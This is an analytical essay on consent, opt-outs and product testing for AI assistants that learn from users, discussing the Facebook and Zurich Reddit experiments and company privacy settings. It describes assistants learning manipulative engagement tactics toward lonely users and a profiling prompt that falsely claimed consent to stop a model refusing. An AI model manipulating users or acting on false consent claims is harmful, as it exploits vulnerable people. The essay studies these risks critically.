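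Such checks might make disclosure more effective than it was with the coin jars. In some later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker doubt that this would happen in medicine, because those experiments made it unrealistically obvious who was lying, whereas a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug can usually claim to believe in it. A company can less easily defend itself that way, because an auditor can send its assistant the same request a thousand times and count how often the conversation ends with a restaurant that pays the company.

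Companies may also try to avoid having to disclose. Cain warns that people will rearrange their affairs to escape a disclosure rule, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off. A restaurant company that had to reveal what the bistro pays for each booking could buy the bistro and truthfully say that no restaurant pays it anything.

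## Can users give informed consent to a system that keeps learning?

Notifying the woman is not the same as getting her permission. Informed consent is voluntary authorisation by a competent person who understands what they are authorising. She can consent to an assistant that keeps learning if the company limits how the assistant learns and for what purposes, and keeps to those limits. She can't consent to whatever the assistant turns out to learn, or on behalf of strangers whose tastes resemble hers.

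### What makes consent valid

Most of the theory comes from medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) list five elements on which writers largely agree: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. They argue that consent requires authorising something, not just submitting to it. Someone who authorises a treatment uses her own right to permit it and takes on some responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given permission for it, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

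Suppose the woman taps "Continue" on the restaurant assistant's opening screen, below a link to the terms.

| Element | What it requires | The woman's tap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company gives her the relevant information | The terms mention "improving our services" but not what the company rewards |
| Understanding | She grasps what she is agreeing to | She doesn't know that her reactions change the questions other people get |
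| Voluntariness | Nobody else controls her decision | Fine if she can phone the restaurant, doubtful if it only takes bookings through the assistant |
| Competence | She is able to make this decision | Yes, though a 12-year-old can tap the same button |
| Authorisation | She intends to give permission | She intends to find a table |

Faden and Beauchamp don't treat the list as a definition. A doctor who needs an operation may already know all about it, and an engineer who built the assistant could consent to it without reading anything about it. They also distinguish autonomous authorisation from "effective consent", which is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a 19-year-old gives her twin a kidney after long, careful thought, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent isn't effective.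 When the woman taps "Continue", the reverse is usually true, since her tap may satisfy the company's rules even though she has authorised nothing.

A strict test of understanding would invalidate much of the consent people give, even in hospitals. A 2015 review by Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials. About 76% understood that they could withdraw, but only 52% understood that chance decided which treatment they received. Online, people often don't read the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child.

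Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, reject the standard view that a person must understand everything the other side has a duty to disclose. They think a trial can sometimes enrol a willing participant who hasn't understood everything disclosed. For the assistant, this would mean the company has to make the whole notice available, but the woman can consent without understanding reinforcement learning, as long as she understands that she is giving permission, roughly what for, and that she can refuse.

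*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the idea that valid consent has to be an autonomous authorisation. If fairness is what matters, we should look more at how the company treated the user than at what she was thinking. This suits a case where one side knows much more than the other. But even a fair transaction requires both sides to know that it is taking place, and a user who thinks she is only booking a table doesn't know that the assistant is also learning from her.

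### Agreeing to next month's policy

Suppose a user agrees in January and the company retrains the assistant every two weeks. By June she has used about ten versions of the assistant that didn't exist when she agreed. The company couldn't have described them to her, because it didn't know what the assistant would learn.

Describing each update to users would hardly help. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identifies a "transparency paradox" in privacy notices. A notice that covers everything a company does is too long and technical for most people to understand, but shortening it enough to be understood leaves out details that matter. The paradox is worse for assistants, because a complete description of an assistant's learned policy would be billions of numbers.

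Faden and Beauchamp allow for broad authorisation, in which a person permits anything that falls within general guidelines. A patient could even authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment, which is tolerable because the doctor has a professional duty to act for her good. A company that rewards its assistant for long conversations has no comparable duty, so a broad agreement with it protects a user only through the limits it places on what the assistant may do.

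The most natural limit on a user's consent is the goal she agreed to. If she agreed that the assistant may change its questions to find meals she will enjoy, her consent covers a new order of questions. If the company starts rewarding the assistant for bookings at restaurants that pay the company, she has not consented to the new policy, even if every question stays the same at first.

But the goal isn't enough, because a company could increase return visits by recommending better restaurants or by making people feel guilty for staying away. The agreement therefore has to limit the means as well. For instance, it could bar the assistant from asking about her feelings, continuing after she says goodbye, or changing its questions according to her mood. These limits can stay in force through hundreds of updates, and she can understand them without knowing anything about the policy.

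### What her answers give away

People usually decide whether to share information one piece at a time. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove points out that harmless pieces can reveal something sensitive when a company combines them, and that nobody can foresee all the combinations.

The figures below are invented. Suppose 2% of diners are pregnant. A woman tells the assistant that she doesn't want wine, would rather avoid raw fish and would like to eat early.

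| Answer | Pregnant diners who give it | Other diners who give it | How much it multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wine | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| No raw fish | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| An early table | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The odds of pregnancy start at 2 to 98. If the three answers are otherwise unrelated, they multiply the odds by 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. The odds become 48 to 98, a probability of about 33%. She freely gave each answer to get help with dinner, but she never agreed to let a company use them to guess whether she is pregnant, which she may not have told her sister.

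A shop that makes such guesses can only use what its customers buy, but an assistant can ask for the information it lacks. If pregnant diners return more often when the assistant offers them quiet early tables, training may favour questions that help it tell which diners are pregnant, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to identify vulnerable users.

A list of purposes can't solve this, since the company would have to list inferences it hasn't discovered yet. But the company can promise to use her answers only for tonight's suggestions, or never to estimate her health, her loneliness or the most she would pay. If it keeps that promise, it matters less that she couldn't foresee what the system could infer.

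A user's answers also affect people who never agreed to anything. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Once a minority of people have revealed something about themselves, a company can infer it about everyone who resembles them. In 2010, Alan Mislove and colleagues predicted some characteristics of social network users with high accuracy from information about only 20% of them.

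A man who never lets the company keep his answers still has to tell the assistant what he wants for dinner. If he asks for an early table and no wine, the assistant can compare him with thousands of people who did share their data. His refusal keeps his own records out of training, but the company can still apply what it learned from others to him.

It would be unreasonable to expect the woman to refuse for his sake, because her answers are a tiny part of the data and the assistant would learn the same thing without them. This is a reason to limit what a company may infer about anyone, instead of relying on each user's consent to produce a fair outcome.

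### When the assistant asks for consent

"Shall I remember this so I can look after you better?" is a request for consent, but it sounds like an offer of kindness. If a company rewards its assistant for every yes, the assistant will learn to ask like this.

The look of a consent request can make people agree without thinking. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool. Many of these users presumably cared about what they were accepting, yet the more the dialog resembled a software licence, the more of them accepted it.

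Companies often compare two versions of a request by how many people accept each one. Suppose 60% accept the first version, and 70% of those can say afterwards what they agreed to. For the second version, the figures are 85% and 30%.

| Version | Accept, out of 100 | Accept and understand, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 42 |
| Friendly | 85 | About 26 |

A company that maximises acceptance will choose the friendly version of the consent request, even though far fewer users give informed consent with that version. A trained assistant could also time the request, asking just after it has found a user a restaurant table on a busy Saturday.

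For informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp require that other people don't substantially control the decision. One friendly sentence hardly amounts to control, but a system that has tested thousands of sentences and picks the one most likely to work on a particular user comes much closer. The safest rule is to keep requests for consent out of the assistant's training. People should write the requests, every user should see the same words, and saying no should take no more effort than saying yes. If the company wants to test the wording, it can ask users afterwards what they agreed to and keep the version that most of them understood.

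### Two experiments without consent

An assistant that tries out different questions to see how people react is experimenting on its users. Two earlier experiments show what can go wrong when people don't know they are taking part.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw on the site. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether moods spread through written posts alone. Software identified posts that contained positive or negative words, then hid some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of friends' negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. In control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

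When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. But they are averages over about 155,000 people per group, so we can't tell from them whether the experiment gave a few people who were already depressed a much worse week.

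The researchers wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that every user's agreement to that policy constituted "informed consent for this research". By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, this was not informed consent, because people can't authorise an experiment they don't know about. Forbes later reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment.

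Two of the authors worked at Cornell University, but its ethics board decided that the project did not fall under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*, which said that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

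From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and nobody on the forum knew that a machine had written them.

The researchers described the design in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 1,061 posts one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

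| Reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Trained on earlier winners | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. More than half of the posts were later deleted, and the researchers excluded them, leaving 478. They also compared the AI's replies, each chosen as the best of 16 drafts, with ordinary comments on the forum. The personalised replies did not do significantly better than the generic ones, so profiling people without their knowledge, which was among the most intrusive parts of the study, seems to have gained almost nothing.

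Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. The moderators replied that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and listed earlier studies the forum had taken part in.

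The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The article also quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent" and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy, evidently to keep it from refusing.

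The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. After the public outcry and Reddit's threat of legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The most lasting damage may be to the forum, whose members now have reason to wonder whether a stranger describing a painful experience is a person.

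Researchers can learn a lot about persuasion from people who have agreed to take part in experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity, by the study's measure.

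But experiments like these may not show what happens in ordinary use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One secretly argued against a person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

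A shopping assistant might have more influence, because political subjects may seldom come up and a view on economic policy is probably harder to change than a choice between two restaurants. The result still partly supports the Zurich researchers' defenders, because realistic settings can overturn what artificial ones suggest, but it doesn't justify what the researchers did. People can knowingly agree not to be told some things, so researchers can recruit them for a study, tell them that they won't learn its exact purpose until later, and explain everything at the end.

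### Which tests need permission?

Companies have a good defence of ordinary A/B tests. If a restaurant company moves the question about price to the beginning for everyone, nobody expects it to ask permission. If it first tries the change on half of its users, fewer people get the new version and the company finds out whether it works, so it would be odd to require consent only for the test.

Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked 5,873 people about changes in areas such as health care, poverty reduction and self-driving cars. In one example, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, and can either print it on their badges or hang it on posters. People often found it acceptable to introduce either option for everyone, but less acceptable to assign patients to one or the other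 at random and compare the results.

Researchers disagree about how general this reaction is. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues (2020) found that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike the worse of the two versions in it. Patrick Heck and colleagues (2020) asked each participant to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them, and reported that many objected to the experiment even though they approved of both policies. Nina Mazar and colleagues (2023) then published a challenge titled *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The reaction evidently exists in some cases, but these studies don't show that users in general oppose being part of a test.

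Surveys can't settle whether a company needs permission. The defence works only if both versions are acceptable on their own, and often they aren't. The Zurich researchers couldn't have argued that it would be fine to send every forum member a false story about rape. The condition is harder to check when an assistant learns by trial and error, because it may try thousands of questions that no employee has read.

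The aim of a test also matters. A company that puts price first to see whether diners enjoy their meals more is looking for something diners also want, but if it makes the same change to see whether they stay longer, it is using their evening to learn how to keep them. It therefore seems reasonable for a company to run a test without specific consent if users would have no good reason to object to any of the versions or to what the company is trying to find out.

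| Test | Result that decides which version wins | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Price before style | How much diners enjoyed their meal | No |
| One question fewer | Whether people found a restaurant they liked | No |
| Price before style | Minutes spent in conversation | Yes |
| Cheerful or gloomy wording | The mood of people's later messages | Yes |
| "Have your evenings been a bit quiet lately?", for people who seem lonely | Return visits | Yes, and the company probably shouldn't run it at all |

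Facebook's experiment resembles the test of gloomy wording. Users had good reason to object to the company testing whether it could lower their mood, even though it already decided which posts they saw and could have hidden the same posts for some ordinary reason.

Companies can still record how long people stay, but they need permission to use that number to choose which version of a product wins a test. They will complain that this is too strict, since almost every product test records it. But they can still treat an increase in conversation time as a sign that a new version may be wasting people's time.

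Another objection is that people who agree to tests differ from people who don't, which could make the results misleading. This is a real problem, but a company could reduce it by inviting a random sample of its users to join a paid panel and comparing those who accept with those who decline. The results would still be less precise than those of a secret test, but wanting to know more precisely how to keep lonely people talking doesn't give a company the right to test them secretly.

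The line also depends on what a company expects, and the company can be wrong. OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update would probably have looked routine beforehand. So even routine tests need a way to stop early, and tests of a learning assistant also need a fixed pool of questions that someone has read and approved. The company should also keep a public record of its tests. After the Zurich case, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the study of technology's effects on society, argued that people deserve to know how and when scientists or companies have systematically influenced their lives.

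### Asking more than once

If one tap in January can't cover everything the assistant later becomes, it could ask again after each change, but users would get too many requests to consider each one. Solove stresses that people deal with far too many companies to manage each one properly. Someone who uses 20 services that each change their policy every two weeks would get 520 requests a year. She would learn to accept them without reading, as the users of Böhme and Köpsell's privacy tool apparently did.

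A just-in-time request appears only when it becomes relevant. For example, the assistant could add "Optional. We also use this to estimate how much you might spend" under the question "Are you celebrating something?" People seem to remember such notices better. In a 2015 study by Rebecca Balebako and colleagues, participants recalled more of an app's privacy notice if they saw it while using the app than if they saw it in the app store. *Meaningful digital consent* recommends giving information in manageable layers and letting each person control how much more they get and when. But every request interrupts the conversation, so a company should save them for questions whose answers it uses in a way diners wouldn't expect.

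The company can also ask separately about each purpose. The woman may be happy for the company to use her answers tonight, unsure about training, and opposed to joining experiments. If one button covers all three, she has to agree to training and experiments to get the table she wants, which makes her consent less voluntary. Separate choices only help if refusing one purpose doesn't make the assistant worse at the others, and the default settings will matter a great deal.

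Biobanks have the same difficulty as a learning assistant, because they store tissue and genetic data for studies that nobody has planned yet. They usually rely on broad consent to future research under certain rules. Under dynamic consent, a term from a research team at Oxford, participants instead get a web page where they can see what they have agreed to, follow how researchers use their samples, and change their minds about particular uses. A long-running health study in South Tyrol was the first biobank project to adopt it. An evaluation after ten years found that few participants had changed their original choices, but that participants valued being able to change them.

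Critics in Norway argued that repeated requests for consent would burden participants with trivial decisions and might drive some of them away. Defenders reply that participants can choose how often researchers contact them. Surveys support both sides. A survey of 1,001 adults in Scotland found a preference for giving consent once at the start over renewing it every five or ten years. In another survey, 58% called renewed consent a waste of time, yet 51% said that being asked for it would make them feel respected and involved, so some people must have held both views.

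Dynamic consent is less promising for a restaurant assistant than for a biobank. Tissue donors have often thought about why they are donating, and an ethics committee examines the studies. Few diners will visit a web page to manage what an assistant learns from their dinner. The company could easily offer one for those who care, but it can't treat everyone else's silence as approval.

Renewed consent works best if the company asks rarely. It should ask again when it changes what it rewards the assistant for, wants a new kind of information, or plans to use old answers for a new purpose, but not every time it retrains the assistant. A company that keeps the same goal for three years would then need only one agreement in that time, plus an occasional request beside an unusual question. Having to ask again after each change of goal would also give companies a reason to keep their goals stable.

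Even when requests for consent are good, people only partly understand what they have accepted. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, but that abolishing it would take too many choices away from people. He wants the law to treat it as something between valid consent and no consent. It would give a company only a limited licence, and the company would still owe its users duties, including loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk.

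This middle position fits the assistant better than either extreme. By tapping, the woman can allow the company to learn which questions help diners find a good meal, because she would expect that and it is unlikely to hurt her. But a tap can't give the company permission to use what it learns against her, even if the terms clearly say that it does.

### When the user is a child

All of this assumes that the user is an adult. Children can understand some of what they agree to, and Faden and Beauchamp note that people who are legally incompetent may sometimes give informed consent. A 16-year-old may understand an assistant better than her parents do. But she may be less able to judge how sharing a photograph or a confession could affect her years later, and the law usually requires a parent's consent.

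On 13 October 2026, a mother in Hawaii filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in California on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data as Eight States File Separate Lawsuits*, the girl began by asking ChatGPT about dinner and homework. She later shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's follow-up questions, memory and copying of a user's style encourage children to reveal more and more.

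OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. But according to the complaint, children only have to give a name, say they are at least 13 and click "Continue". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains that the family relies on a California law under which a minor's statement that a parent has agreed does not count as consent. The family also argues that another law voids the whole contract for minors, including the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration.

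The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who clicked the button while under 18 and then gave ChatGPT any data since November 2022. The family wants a share of OpenAI, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data each child supplied. They argue that someone who steals grapes and makes wine should pay for the wine. No court has ruled on any of this. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI the next day also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. OpenAI disagrees with the states' allegations.

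If the family wins, companies will have to get consent from parents instead of accepting a child's word for it. That would make the consent effective, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, but it wouldn't make it well informed. A mother who agrees to homework help can't foresee that the conversation will turn to her daughter's weight, because that depends on what her daughter reveals and what the assistant has learned to ask next. Reading every conversation would give her more control but would take away privacy that a 16-year-old can reasonably expect.

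Checking parents' consent also requires finding out which users are children and who their parents are, so a company may have to collect more personal information in order to limit how much people give it. The company can avoid some of that collection by making the assistant safe for children even when it doesn't know their age. It could leave conversations out of training when the user seems to be a minor, and never reward the assistant for drawing personal details out of anyone. A parent could still allow more if the child also agrees, but the child's protection wouldn't depend on someone reading the terms.

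## What should an opt-out cover, and what can it not undo?

Suppose the woman looking for a restaurant reads the company's notice and decides she doesn't want to help train its assistant. A switch in the settings can keep her future conversations out of training. It can't remove what existing models have already learned from her, or stop the assistant from using what it learned from other people when it talks to her. If she objects to the questions themselves, the company has to give her an assistant that asks different ones.

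### Six things to refuse

| What she refuses | What the company must stop doing | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting its models with her conversations and reactions | An employee reads a conversation to investigate abuse |
| Human review | Letting people read her conversations | Software trains on them unread |
| Memory and personalisation | Fitting its questions to what she said on earlier visits | Tonight's answers shape tonight's questions |
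| Product tests | Giving her trial versions and counting her behaviour when it picks a winner | She gets the version that won among other users |
| Advertising use | Choosing advertisements from her conversations | She sees advertisements chosen in another way |
| Questions trained for engagement | Asking her questions that training selected because they keep people talking | The company stores and trains on what she says |

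ChatGPT separates some of these uses. Memory and training have separate settings, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other. Advertising also has its own controls, but OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that users who turn off personalised advertisements still see ones that match the current conversation.

Refusing advertisements doesn't always remove the company's commercial interest. Meta (2026) says that its personal agent, Muse, doesn't share conversations with the company's advertising systems. But *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects to profit from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions. If Meta rewarded Muse for completed purchases, a user who had refused every advertisement could still get questions that lead to a sale.

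OpenAI says that authorised employees and outside service providers may read conversations to investigate abuse, give support and deal with legal matters, and also to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI's help page now mentions the service providers, but a court would also want to know what the company told users when they wrote their messages.

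Product tests get the least attention, and none of the four companies discussed below says that its training switch also opts users out of them. Google keeps some information, such as how often a person uses its Gemini assistant, until that person deletes their whole Google account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). A company can use usage figures like this to choose between two versions of an assistant without training on anyone's words.

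### Five users can teach a tactic

Suppose a restaurant assistant has 1,000 users, and 20 of them are easily influenced because they are lonely and a question about their evenings keeps them talking. Each of the 20 uses the assistant three times a week. The company rewards the assistant for long conversations, and it takes about 300 training conversations with such people before the assistant reliably asks them about their evenings.

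| Who opts out of training | Conversations a week that can teach the tactic | Weeks until the assistant learns it | Lonely users who then meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 15 of the 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| All 20 | 0 | Never, from these users | 0 |

If 15 of the 20 people opt out, the assistant learns the tactic 15 weeks later. It then uses the tactic on all 20, because it responds to signs in the conversation, such as a table for one or a long reply late at night, and not to anyone's privacy settings. This resembles Barocas and Nissenbaum's "tyranny of the minority", in which data from a few people is used to infer facts about the rest, except that here the assistant learns a tactic to use on them.

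The five who stay make up about 0.5% of the people whose data the company can use. Williams and colleagues found targeted manipulation when 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, so with a smaller share the model might learn to manipulate too weakly or too slowly. But if a service has ten million users, 0.5% is 50,000 people, enough to provide plenty of data.

Turning off memory would protect the 15 a little more, because the assistant would have to identify them again each time. But the assistant chooses the questions, and it needs only one revealing answer to identify them.

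### What the companies' switches do

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out what happens when a user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini refuses. For Muse, GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) summarises Meta's guide. These were the settings for personal accounts in late 2026:

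| Product | Training at the start | What the company may still use after a refusal | How long it keeps conversations | Conversations from before the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Conversations the user rates, and sessions in a special cybersecurity programme | In the user's history until she deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI promises only to leave out new ones |
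| Claude | The user has to choose | Conversations the user rates, and ones that safety systems flag | Up to 5 years if she allows training; up to 30 days after she deletes them, with exceptions | Left out of future training, but not of finished models or training under way |
| Gemini | On | Conversations sent with feedback, and anonymised data | 18 months unless she changes it; 72 hours if she refuses; up to 3 years once a reviewer has seen them | The switch covers future ones, and she must delete old ones separately |
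| Muse | On | Whatever it needs to carry out her tasks | Separate controls for saved conversations | Left out of future training |

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' Claude conversations only if they had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change to training on them unless the user opts out. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Requiring a choice is better than treating silence as consent, because nobody is included without seeing the question, but its fairness depends on how the screen is designed.

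The exception for ratings matters most for an assistant that learns from reactions. Suppose a woman has refused training, and the assistant asks whether her evenings have been quiet. She finds the question intrusive and taps thumbs-down. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic also stores the entire conversation and may train on it, though it first separates the feedback from her user ID. Google collects her feedback along with the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files in them. People who have refused training therefore can't rate a bad question without also submitting the conversation it appeared in.

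Exceptions for safety are easier to defend. Under *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. If people could opt out of safety checks, those planning a crime would be among the first to do so. But a safety exception should cover only safety work. Anthropic says its exception helps it improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for its safeguards team.

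Google's settings also don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Anonymised data may protect users' identities well and still be enough to train a question policy, because a company can learn that lonely people reply to an assistant's questions even if it can't identify them.

Muse's switch doesn't cover Meta's older assistant. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features as training data, and Fried notes that some of Muse's protections don't apply to Meta AI inside Facebook or Instagram. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and advertisements in most regions, as Meta (2025) announced. People can adjust which advertisements they see, but Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep conversations from influencing them was not to use Meta AI. Meta excludes some subjects from advertising,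 including health, religion and politics, but loneliness is excluded only if Meta counts it as health.

Retention can be just as open-ended. Meta decides case by case how long it needs to keep some of the data its Meta AI app generates.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The study examined written policies, so it couldn't establish how the companies actually handle the data. King told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what companies remove from the data or how they clean it before training.

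### Consent or legitimate interests

In the EU, a company's legal ground for using personal data largely determines whether it may turn training on by default. Two of the GDPR's grounds matter most here.

If the company relies on consent, the user must actively agree first. In the Planet49 case in 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The user can later withdraw her consent, and this must be as easy as giving it. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it can begin without asking her. Its interest must be lawful, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and her interests must not outweigh its own. She can then object, so in practice this ground gives her an opt-out.

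Google uses both grounds for the same assistant. It relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with what people type, and on consent to improve its services with their audio and live recordings, which it leaves out by default. A user who types "I've been on my own a lot lately" therefore has to find a switch, while one who says it aloud has more protection for the recording. (Google treats the written transcript like typed text.)

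The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, it accepts that a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests to develop an AI model, such as one for a conversational assistant, but regulators have to judge each case. They should consider what people could reasonably expect and what the company has done to protect them. One safeguard the Board suggests is letting people opt out before training begins, without giving a reason.

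By this standard, the restaurant company can fairly argue for learning which suggestions led to good meals, since a diner would expect that. It would find it harder to explain why she should expect it to learn how to keep her from leaving.

The opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind courts, but a German court soon reached a similar conclusion. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interests as a legal ground, partly because Meta let people object. The ruling gives limited support for training on private conversations with an assistant, because it came from an urgent proceeding and concerned public posts.

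Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to the use of her data on grounds relating to her own situation, but the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that override hers. Only an objection to direct marketing always succeeds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object to that use of their data.

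An objection also can't cover everything other people reveal. A 2025 version of Meta's objection form applies to public posts and interactions with Meta's AI features, but Meta may still process information about someone who objects, for example if she appears in another person's photograph.

The right to erasure lets people demand that a company delete their personal data in some circumstances, including after a successful objection. It clearly applies to stored conversations. Whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether someone could extract personal data from it, and the Board doesn't treat every model as anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator might order it to delete the model. But a question policy can harm a person without containing anything about her. For example, the rule "Ask people who book a table for one about their evenings" isn't personal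 data, so the woman can't have it erased.

California's new rules on automated decisions have limited relevance here. They require businesses to give people notice and, with some exceptions, an opt-out when using technology to replace human judgement in "significant" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education or health care. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules exclude advertising, and suggesting a restaurant doesn't count as a significant decision. The state's privacy agency also dropped an earlier draft that would have let people opt out of some uses of their data for training.

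### What a default does

Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse tested the effect of defaults on privacy choices in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). They asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

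Defaults don't always have such a large effect. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 experiments on defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation. By the conversion used earlier for questions about future behaviour, that would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 75%, a far larger effect than asking them about it has.

The layout of a consent screen also affects how many people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 40 people as they browsed the web. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but a much larger field study supports the same conclusion. Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) tested notices on a German shopping site with more than 80,000 visitors and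 concluded that fewer than 0.1% would actively accept third-party cookies if every purpose were off by default.

Many visitors ignore a cookie notice altogether, so that last figure doesn't mean that 99.9% of people objected to the cookies. The company has to treat ignoring the notice as a refusal under opt-in, but treats it as permission under opt-out. Neither number measures how many people would agree if they stopped to think.

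The layout of a consent screen can matter a lot. In 2025, existing Claude users chose their training setting on a screen that, TechCrunch reported, had a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch for training that was already on. Users had to make a choice, but anyone who tapped the button without changing the switch agreed to training.

Companies can also announce a change without really asking users to make a decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Meta emailed users to say it would start using their interactions with AIs "to personalize your experiences and ads", but didn't give them a meaningful choice, such as an opt-in. EPIC added that most users don't follow company blogs.

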